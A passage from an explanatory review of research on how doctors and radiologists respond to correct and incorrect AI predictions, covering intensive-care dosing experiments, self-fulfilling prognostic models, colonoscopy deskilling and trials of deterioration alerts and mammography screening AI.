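Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where doctors didn't stop the advice and asked for a second opinion, usually from someone more senior. They assume that the senior doctor would have stopped it. Doctors also wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice, so some of those requests had nothing to do with spotting an error. If requests for a second opinion don't count as rejections, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

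Stopping 29% of safe advice could become a problem if unsafe advice were rare. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, these doctors would stop about 8 of those and 287 of the 990 safe ones. The doctors might be right to stop some of those 287, since "safe" only meant that the dose wasn't dangerous, and nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis. But a hospital would struggle to find the 8 dangerous recommendations among the roughly 295 that doctors stopped.

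The unsafe advice also influenced the doses that doctors chose themselves. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour) than after safe advice (80). Weight of advice did not differ detectably between safe and unsafe advice, but this measure does not show how large a shift is, and even a small shift toward a wildly wrong dose can be dangerous. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help.

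These doctors resisted bad advice much better than participants in most of the diagnostic experiments, probably because the errors were easier to see. The researchers deliberately made the doses extreme and checked with other specialists that they were inappropriate. An intensive-care doctor knows roughly the normal dose range, so an extreme number looks wrong by itself, whereas a wrong diagnosis usually looks plausible. If an AI system suggests pneumonia when a patient has heart failure, the doctor has to return to the evidence to reject it, because pneumonia is also a common and plausible cause of breathing trouble.

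Eye-tracking supports this explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) covers the 19 doctors whose gaze the equipment could follow. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference for the explanations. Festor and colleagues report that the doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have compared the AI's dose with the one they already had in mind.

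Other features of the experiment may also have helped. The doctors had committed to their own doses first and were under no time pressure. They knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop each recommendation, which invites suspicion. The experiment didn't vary any of these features, so it can't show which mattered. It also can't show how doctors would handle a dose that was 30% too high, which might look like an ordinary difference of opinion, since the doctors' own first doses varied widely even with the same information.

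In the experiment, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to allowing it. That is too few to estimate how often colleagues would have this effect, but it shows that advice a doctor has rejected can still reach her patient if a colleague persuades her to accept it.

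### When recoveries contradict the AI

A doctor who follows a bad recommendation might learn from what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an unusually good chance to do so. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

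The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both categories recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each category from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, or 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

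| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label and finished the session believing that it worked better in those patients. In the first experiment, many patients with the other label therefore did not receive a drug that would have helped them.

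Following the labels also produced evidence that seemed to support them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because physicians treated more of the first group. A physician who looked only at which group did better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients.

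Even that comparison would have been inconclusive in the first experiment. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In samples of that size, two groups with the same true recovery rate will differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A physician who started with good reason to trust the AI could still reasonably suspect a difference at the end. The 60 patients gave physicians only weak evidence against the labels, although Vinas and colleagues treat the physicians' continued trust as a failure to learn.

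The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, about 18 of whom would have recovered, yet physicians still rated the useless drug well above 0. Some may have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered. That was 70%, close to their ratings for the "highly sensitive" category, but this misunderstanding wouldn't explain why they rated the other category 20 points lower.

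In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher were not detectably more likely to treat according to its labels. The second experiment didn't include this question. Neither experiment had a group whose labels came from a person, so they can't show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistake with labels not specifically described as coming from AI, which suggests that any official-looking label might have this effect.

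Real doctors know much more about their patients than just a label, and this could help them notice an error. But they usually get worse feedback. A patient may recover weeks later, at home or under another doctor, and cases with AI predictions are mixed in with hundreds of others. Few doctors will ever see 60 comparable patients in a row and immediately learn what happened to each.

### How a wrong prediction can come true

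Outcomes can also mislead more seriously when the prediction affects the treatment and the treatment affects the outcome. Suppose an AI system flags 100 patients as likely to die, of whom 40 would survive with treatment and none without it. If doctors treat everyone, 60 patients die, and the flag is right 60% of the time.

Now suppose that doctors trust the flag enough to withhold treatment from half of these patients, chosen at random. Of the 50 they treat, 20 survive. The other 50 all die. Withholding treatment raises the number of deaths from 60 to 80, but the flag is now right 80% of the time. If doctors withheld treatment from all 100, all of them would die and the flag would be right every time.

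*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Of the 50 untreated patients in the example, 20 died because of the prediction and 30 would have died anyway. Nobody could tell the two groups apart from the deaths alone, because acting on the prediction removed the evidence that would have shown when it was right.

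*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how the problem appears in the statistics that hospitals use to monitor AI systems. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks patients, stays the same or rises once doctors use it to decide on treatment. A self-fulfilling model can also be harmful, which the paper defines as leaving some group of patients worse off than before doctors used it.

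Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been giving it to everyone but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients who benefited most from it.

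With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, and assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, the result might look like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.55 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

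Thirty more patients die, and the model now seems much better at predicting who will survive. A hospital that monitored only the area under the curve would see this as a success.

A successful model can look worse for the same reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure never falls. If 40 of every 100 flagged patients would have developed low blood pressure without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases, only 20 do. The flag then seems wrong 80% of the time, although it has helped 20 patients. A doctor who judged AI systems by whether their predictions came true would come to trust this one less than the one that caused 20 deaths.

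A rising score isn't always a bad sign either. If a hospital had previously given radiotherapy to nobody and began treating the patients with the best predicted survival, a rise in the area under the curve would mean that the treatment was helping them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and one treatment that doctors had previously given to everyone or to no one. They show that the meaning of a rise or fall in this setting depends on whom doctors treated before and on whether the model predicts something good or bad. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the score would be even harder to interpret there.

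They also show that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has been useless for choosing treatment. If the model predicted a 40% risk of a bad outcome for a group of patients and doctors used that prediction to treat them better, fewer than 40% should have that outcome afterwards. If 40% still do, the change in treatment made no difference to them.

Retraining the model on recent patients can make the problem permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance is at least 10%, so he doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts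 a 0% chance for the next patient like him. ECMO might have improved greatly in the meantime, but these patients never received it, so their records can't show this.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and to learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But doctors rarely choose these patients at random. They may have treated them because they looked stronger than their doctors would expect from their records, in which case their survival would make the treatment seem more effective than it is.

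In the example of the 100 flagged patients, doctors chose at random which half to treat, so comparing the two halves would show that 40% survived with treatment and none without it. A randomized trial creates such a comparison deliberately. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use a model or not, then comparing how their patients do. These trials are slow and expensive, but they measure whether patients benefit from the model, which can't be determined from its accuracy after deployment.

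### Whether doctors lose skill without noticing

Doctors can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they can still do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

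Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

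The study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop. The two periods involved different patients, and adjusting for age and sex can't remove every difference between them. There were no comparison centres that continued without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully.

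Even if AI was the cause, an experienced doctor is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. She may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and stopped searching as actively. That would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it, and test them again after a further period without AI.

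The doctors themselves would be unlikely to notice a drop of this size. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees an apparently healthy bowel and sends the patient home. If the adenoma becomes cancer, that may take years, and another doctor may find it.

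## What happens in hospitals and screening programmes

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed clinicians a prediction and asked them to respond. In a working hospital, clinicians may never open the screen that displays it. Researchers studying AI in real care therefore have to check separately whether clinicians saw the prediction, whether it changed their judgment, and whether patients did better.

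Patient outcomes alone don't show whether a risk score changed doctors' judgments. If fewer patients die after a hospital installs a score, it may have changed what doctors thought, or it may have brought a second team to the bedside without changing the first doctor's opinion. If outcomes don't improve, doctors may have considered the score and disagreed with it, or they may never have looked at it.

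### A risk score that few doctors looked at

*Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge* (Major, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a risk score at four NYU Langone Health hospitals in New York. Every 30 minutes, software estimated each COVID-19 patient's risk of complications over the next four days and coloured the result green, orange or red. The researchers hoped that doctors would send patients with green scores home sooner. Doctors saw the scores for a randomly chosen half of the patients and a grey "NA" for the other half.

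The main analysis covered 1,010 patients who had at least one green score. After their first green score, patients with visible scores stayed in hospital for a median of 3.18 days and the others for 3.23 days, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths and returns to hospital did not differ detectably between the groups either.

It is hard to tell how many doctors saw the scores. The records system counted a display each time it prepared a score for the screen, even if the doctor never scrolled far enough down the list to see it. The researchers also couldn't match the counts to particular doctors or patients. A fuller report appeared only when someone chose to open it, which happened about four times per patient per week. The researchers later checked one group of hospital doctors and found that only 5 of the 22 who had regularly treated COVID-19 patients had added the score to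 their patient lists.

Suppose those five treated 5/22 of the patients and the score led them to send each one home half a day earlier. The average stay across all patients would fall by only 0.11 days. The researchers planned the trial to detect a half-day difference, so it would very probably have missed one this small. The result is good evidence that putting a score in an optional column doesn't shorten stays much, but weak evidence about how doctors respond to a score they have read.

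Some doctors may also have agreed with a green score that a patient was medically ready to leave, but kept the patient because they had nowhere to go. Major and colleagues point out that some nursing homes required a negative COVID-19 test before admitting anyone.

### A pop-up message in Chilean clinics

Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, studied a pop-up warning that was much harder to overlook. ACHS, a Chilean insurer that covers about 2.6 million workers, showed it to doctors at its 82 clinics. When a worker comes to a clinic, a doctor decides whether the injury or illness is work-related. If it is, ACHS pays for treatment and the worker's full salary during sick leave. The pop-up appeared as soon as a doctor typed in a diagnosis that ACHS had seldom covered, and warned that the case was probably not eligible. ACHS introduced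 it in 25 randomly chosen clinics in November 2019 and in the rest three months later.

The researchers compared the change in coverage at the 25 clinics with the change at the others over the same months. Coverage fell by 3.9 percentage points, or 11%, for diagnoses that triggered the message, and didn't detectably change for other diagnoses. Most of the drop came from diagnoses that doctors had covered moderately often, where they had most reason to be unsure.

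The message clearly changed decisions, but it may not have improved them. Alé-Chilet and colleagues measured quality by how often a committee in each clinic overturned decisions when it reviewed them the next day. The committee members knew about the pilot but not which cases had triggered the message. Reversals fell by 2 percentage points, or 63%, so the doctors had moved closer to the committee's view. But the committee works for the insurer, which saves money when it refuses coverage. If a doctor wrongly turned a worker away and the committee agreed, the decision would count as correct.

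The prediction was also the same for every worker with that diagnosis, while the doctor could ask how the accident had happened. She might reasonably give the message some weight as a reminder of how rarely such cases qualify. She might also take it as a hint about what her employer wanted. The researchers compared doctors with different amounts of experience and different habits of granting coverage, and found signs of both. Like the fear of lawsuits, a prediction can change a decision without changing what the doctor believes. The study is a working paper, and one of its authors was an ACHS employee until 2021.

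### Patients on either side of an alert threshold

When a hospital can't randomize, it may still be able to learn something from the way its alerts work. Suppose software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 65. Patients who trigger alerts are sicker than those who don't, so a simple comparison would make the alert look deadly. But a patient at 64 and a patient at 66 are nearly alike, except that only the second triggers an alert. A *regression discontinuity* design compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it:

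effect at the threshold = outcome rate just above − outcome rate just below

Few patients have scores of exactly 64 or 66, so researchers usually fit a trend to the data on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the two trends there. If the complication rate at a score of 65 is 30% according to the trend from below and 20% according to the trend from above, the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues used the same idea to measure the jump in vets' answers at the software's 60% threshold.

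Comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold can show the alert's effect only if nothing else changes at the threshold and staff can't push a patient's score over it. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, say this method can be nearly as reliable as a randomized trial for patients near the threshold, but the usual version assumes that the model and the threshold stay fixed. If a hospital retrains its model on recent patients, the care one patient gets can affect whether a later one triggers an alert. The researchers propose a correction that uses the score each patient would have had under earlier versions of the model.

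*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, used regression discontinuity to study the Epic Deterioration Index, a score available in a widely used health-record system. According to *The Hospitalist*, the study took place at Stanford's hospital, and the software calculated scores every 15 minutes. The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients who entered four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022.

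The researchers counted an escalation of care if staff called a rapid response team (specialists who come quickly to a deteriorating patient) or moved the patient to intensive care, or if the patient's heart stopped. At the threshold, the risk of escalation was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could have been very large or very small. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, not to those with much higher scores, whom staff might have recognized as very ill without the alert.

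When a patient's score crossed the threshold, the alert also started a routine in which nurses and doctors worked together on the patient's care. A nurse and a doctor who stop to discuss a patient may notice a problem even if the score is useless. To separate the effect of the score from that of the routine, researchers could start the routine for some patients without showing a score, and show other patients' scores without starting the routine.

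The outcome is also hard to interpret, because two of its three parts depend on decisions by staff. Escalations may have dropped because alerts led doctors to treat patients earlier, and those patients recovered without needing the rapid response team, which would be a real benefit. But escalations could also have dropped because staff felt they had the problem under control and called the team less readily.

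### Automatic paging in New Jersey

A later study of the same score, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, included 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw death rates give a reduction of about 24% (0.186/0.814 compared with 0.231/0.769), so differences between the patients probably explain part of the drop.

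At these hospitals, when the score passed 60, the software sent a notification straight to the phones of the rapid response team, rather than relying on the treating doctor to notice the score, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. It sent no notification for patients who had recently triggered a response or were already receiving intensive care. The share of high-risk stays that included a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

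A patient could have benefited from the alert because a specialist came to examine him, even if the treating doctor's judgment of him did not change. The hospitals had also trained their staff and added alerts to the health record. The researchers attribute the benefit to the whole package, and Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

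In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that improved over the same period would make the system look more effective. The high-risk group may also have changed. The score uses nursing assessments, and newly trained nurses might record these more often. If that raised more patients with moderate illness above a score of 60, the death rate in the group would fall even if the system saved nobody. Adjusting for risk should remove some of this effect, but not necessarily all.

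The two studies also treat a call to the rapid response team in opposite ways. At Stanford a call counted as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey more calls were part of the plan for saving lives. Neither choice is unreasonable, so a hospital can't use the number of calls to measure how well its patients are doing.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, compared patients whose alerts reached staff with patients for whom the software generated an alert but didn't send it. Patients in the first group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. This is a better test than a before-and-after comparison, and because both groups had worrying scores, it doesn't compare sick patients with healthy ones. But the researchers did not assign patients to the groups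 at random.

A trial that randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, provides stronger evidence that a warning system can save lives. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The software analysed nurses' routine documentation, so its warnings may have alerted doctors to concerns that nurses already had, rather than to something none of the staff knew. Randomization makes it much more likely that the system caused the lower death rate, but it doesn't show whether the system worked by changing anyone's estimate of a patient's risk.

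### An anecdote about a sepsis alert

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a dispute over an alert. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys weren't working properly, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead.

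This is an anecdote, told by one of the people in the dispute a few years later. The hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done, and the article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis.

If she did, researchers who classified alerts as right or wrong would count this one as right, even though the treatment could have injured her. The danger came from a protocol that called for fluids based on a risk score without accounting for her kidneys. The case also involved three people with different amounts of authority, while most experiments test one clinician at a time. The alert didn't make Hart more inclined to give fluids, but another nurse might have given them if the doctor hadn't stepped in.

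### Breast screening before and after modern AI

Researchers can study the effects of AI more easily in breast screening than in most hospital care. Radiologists perform the same task for hundreds of thousands of women, biopsies provide a good reference standard, and many missed cancers are eventually diagnosed.

Many American clinics adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms long before today's AI, with discouraging results. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes it as software that highlights suspicious findings on an image. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues found that its use was associated with lower overall accuracy, and in 2015, Lehman and colleagues found no evidence that it made radiologists more accurate. Neither study randomized women or radiologists, but there was little evidence that the software found more cancers, which is why clinics had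 bought it.

The best test of modern AI in screening is MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

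*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the main results of a trial in which researchers assigned women to groups between April 2021 and December 2022. The results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates.

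| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this difference of about 11 women (82 compared with 93) could easily be due to chance. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the rate was not meaningfully higher with AI.

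The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity goes up whenever radiologists find more cancers, including any that would never have made the woman ill. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Radiologists found about 74 more cancers in the AI group than they would have at the other group's rate, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. The next screening would probably have caught some of them, and finding those earlier is a benefit if earlier treatment works better. Others may have been harmless. The expert panel behind the European position paper thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not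 spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI shows that screening with AI can find more cancers with much less work, but it doesn't show how the AI changed radiologists' judgments. A mark may have drawn a radiologist's attention to a tumour she would have missed, or a high score may have made her look longer at the whole image. The researchers compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so the result combines any such effects with the effect of switching from two readers to one for most women.

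The trial also provides some evidence about complacency. A radiologist who knows that the software gave a mammogram a low score might skim it, with no second radiologist to catch what she missed. In Norwegian screening records, the software version used in MASAI gave scores below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found. If low scores had made the Swedish radiologists much more careless, interval cancers should have increased, but they didn't. Gains on high-scoring mammograms could still have masked a small effect.

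In the same Norwegian records, the software gave its highest score to about 45% of the mammograms of women whose cancers appeared after a clear screening result. This suggests that radiologists could find some of these cancers earlier by taking high scores seriously.

### Cancers that only the software flagged

In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and the software acted as an independent third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. If the AI's score passed a set level, the mammogram went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0 to 9%), with 4% fewer women recalled for further tests.

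The AI couldn't have changed the first two readings in this design, so it could have influenced human judgment only in the consensus discussion. The benefit came from adding a separate opinion, which a radiologist who has already seen the software's marks no longer provides.

PRAIM, a study of 12 German screening sites, shows in unusual detail what radiologists do with AI predictions in everyday work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged the mammograms it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For those it rated most suspicious, it had a "safety net", which showed nothing while the radiologist read the image. If she then called the mammogram clear, the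 software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area, and prompted her to reconsider.

This is close to the judge-advisor experiments described earlier, but with real patients. Radiologists saw the warning on 2,233 mammograms and accepted it on 1,077 (48%). After a consensus conference, doctors recalled 541 of the women with accepted warnings, and 204 of them (38%) had breast cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

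Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating slightly when they say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The other could have spotted some of the same tumours and sent those women to the consensus conference anyway.

Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the 1,156 warnings. If none of those women had cancer, radiologists accepted every correct warning, and their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 100%. If cancer was as common among those women as among women whose warnings were accepted, radiologists rejected about 219 correct warnings, and their RAIR was 48%. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

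### Scans that the software called normal

The "normal" tag could cause the opposite error, in which a radiologist trusts the tag and misses a cancer. The software also analysed the control group's mammograms, which radiologists reported without AI support, so the published counts allow a rough comparison.

| Mammograms the software tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
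| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Woman recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group didn't treat the tag as final, since they sent about one in 20 of these mammograms to a consensus conference, almost the same share as in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might usefully exploit automation bias by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women. These raw counts don't support that, because the recall rate was slightly higher in the AI group.

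But radiologists in the AI group found cancer in tagged mammograms only about half as often as those in the control group. They found 20 cancers, and would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. If the tag caused this difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 linked to the safety net.

The tag may not have caused the difference, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. Radiologists also chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram might have switched to her older software, which could enlarge all four images at once, and the cancer would then have been counted in the control group.

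Radiologists did switch between the two programs. Some read all the tagged mammograms in the AI software and then the rest in the older software, partly because it made colleagues' markings easier to compare. This left the control group with more of the suspicious mammograms. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by giving more weight to comparable cases, matched by the AI's prediction and the radiologists who read them.

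After that correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before the correction, the recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without, so the finding that AI didn't lead to more recalls depends entirely on the correction. Several further checks supported the correction, but a randomized trial wouldn't have needed it. Some of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

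As in MASAI, some of the extra cancers may never become dangerous. There was one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Tagged mammograms are easier, so part of that gap would exist without the tag, and the researchers couldn't time readings in the control group. They calculated that if the software had cleared every tagged mammogram without a radiologist, the number of readings would have fallen by 57%, and the gain in cancers found would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. This resembles the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues recommended, which was also calculated but not tried.

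### Why wrong predictions are hard to study in live care

Researchers can't introduce errors into real care, so they have to wait for the software to make them, and a good system makes few. Among the nearly half a million women who took part in PRAIM, there were 45 known cancers that the software had tagged as normal.

They also have trouble finding the errors that do the most harm. Those 45 cancers were found because someone disagreed with the tag. When a radiologist agrees with a wrong "normal" tag, the mistake stays hidden until the woman develops symptoms or is screened again.

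False alarms are also hard to confirm. Doctors don't biopsy women they consider healthy, so a warning they reject can't be checked against a reference standard for years. Risk scores are even harder to check, because treatment can prevent the predicted event, and a prediction of a poor outcome can help cause it.

The safety net in PRAIM is triggered only after the radiologist has given her first answer, but with most hospital software, the record contains only her final decision. If she missed a tumour after a reassuring prediction, the chart doesn't show whether she would have seen it on her own.

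### How a trial can change the behaviour it measures

A randomized trial in live care can also give a misleading answer because clinicians react to the trial's design. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, start from an assumption that most trials make, which is that showing a prediction for one case doesn't affect decisions about any other. They argue that it often does. In one of their models, the decision maker becomes more willing to follow predictions as she sees them more often:

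chance of following the next prediction = baseline + f(share of earlier cases with a prediction)

Here f increases with the share of a doctor's cases that have come with predictions. In the simplest version, she follows predictions only if that share is above a fixed threshold. Suppose one doctor's threshold is 60%. If a trial provides predictions for half of her patients, she will usually ignore them because she prefers to handle all her patients the same way, and researchers will then find no effect. If the hospital later gives her a prediction for every patient, she will follow all of them.

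Raji and Liu model two other reactions. Someone with limited time may respond less to each alert as alerts become more frequent, so the alert threshold researchers choose affects how seriously she takes them. Someone who learns how cases turn out may follow fewer predictions after seeing some prove wrong. A trial of an early, inaccurate version could then underestimate how much she would rely on a better one, whether that reliance would help or harm.

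The evidence comes from simulations using data from outside medicine. In a Wisconsin trial, one judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers, and the simulations tested how different trial designs would have changed the result. They show that these reactions could distort a trial, but not that clinicians have them.

The COVID-19 trial by Major and colleagues showed doctors scores for half of each doctor's patients. This design could exaggerate the difference between the two groups of patients, but it may also have shrunk it. The researchers suggest that doctors could have learned from the scores what a patient ready for discharge looks like, then applied this to patients whose scores were hidden.

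Randomizing whole wards avoids this mixing, as long as staff don't move between wards. It also lets clinicians see predictions as often as they would in normal use. But it requires many more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar care and outcomes. To measure the reaction, researchers could show predictions for a quarter of patients on some wards, half on others and all on the rest.

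## What reduces harm from incorrect predictions

AI systems will sometimes be wrong, but hospitals can change what clinicians see and when they see it. A hospital might ask doctors to record their own judgment before seeing the prediction, hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, or show a warning beside them. Each measure could prevent some of the harm from wrong predictions but also lose some of the benefit from correct ones.

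The system's error rate determines how much each of these effects matters. As before, let p be the share of predictions that are good, g the points of accuracy a good one adds, and h the points a bad one removes. A measure that removes a share r of the harm and gives up a share c of the benefit raises average accuracy if

(1 − p) × h × r > p × g × c

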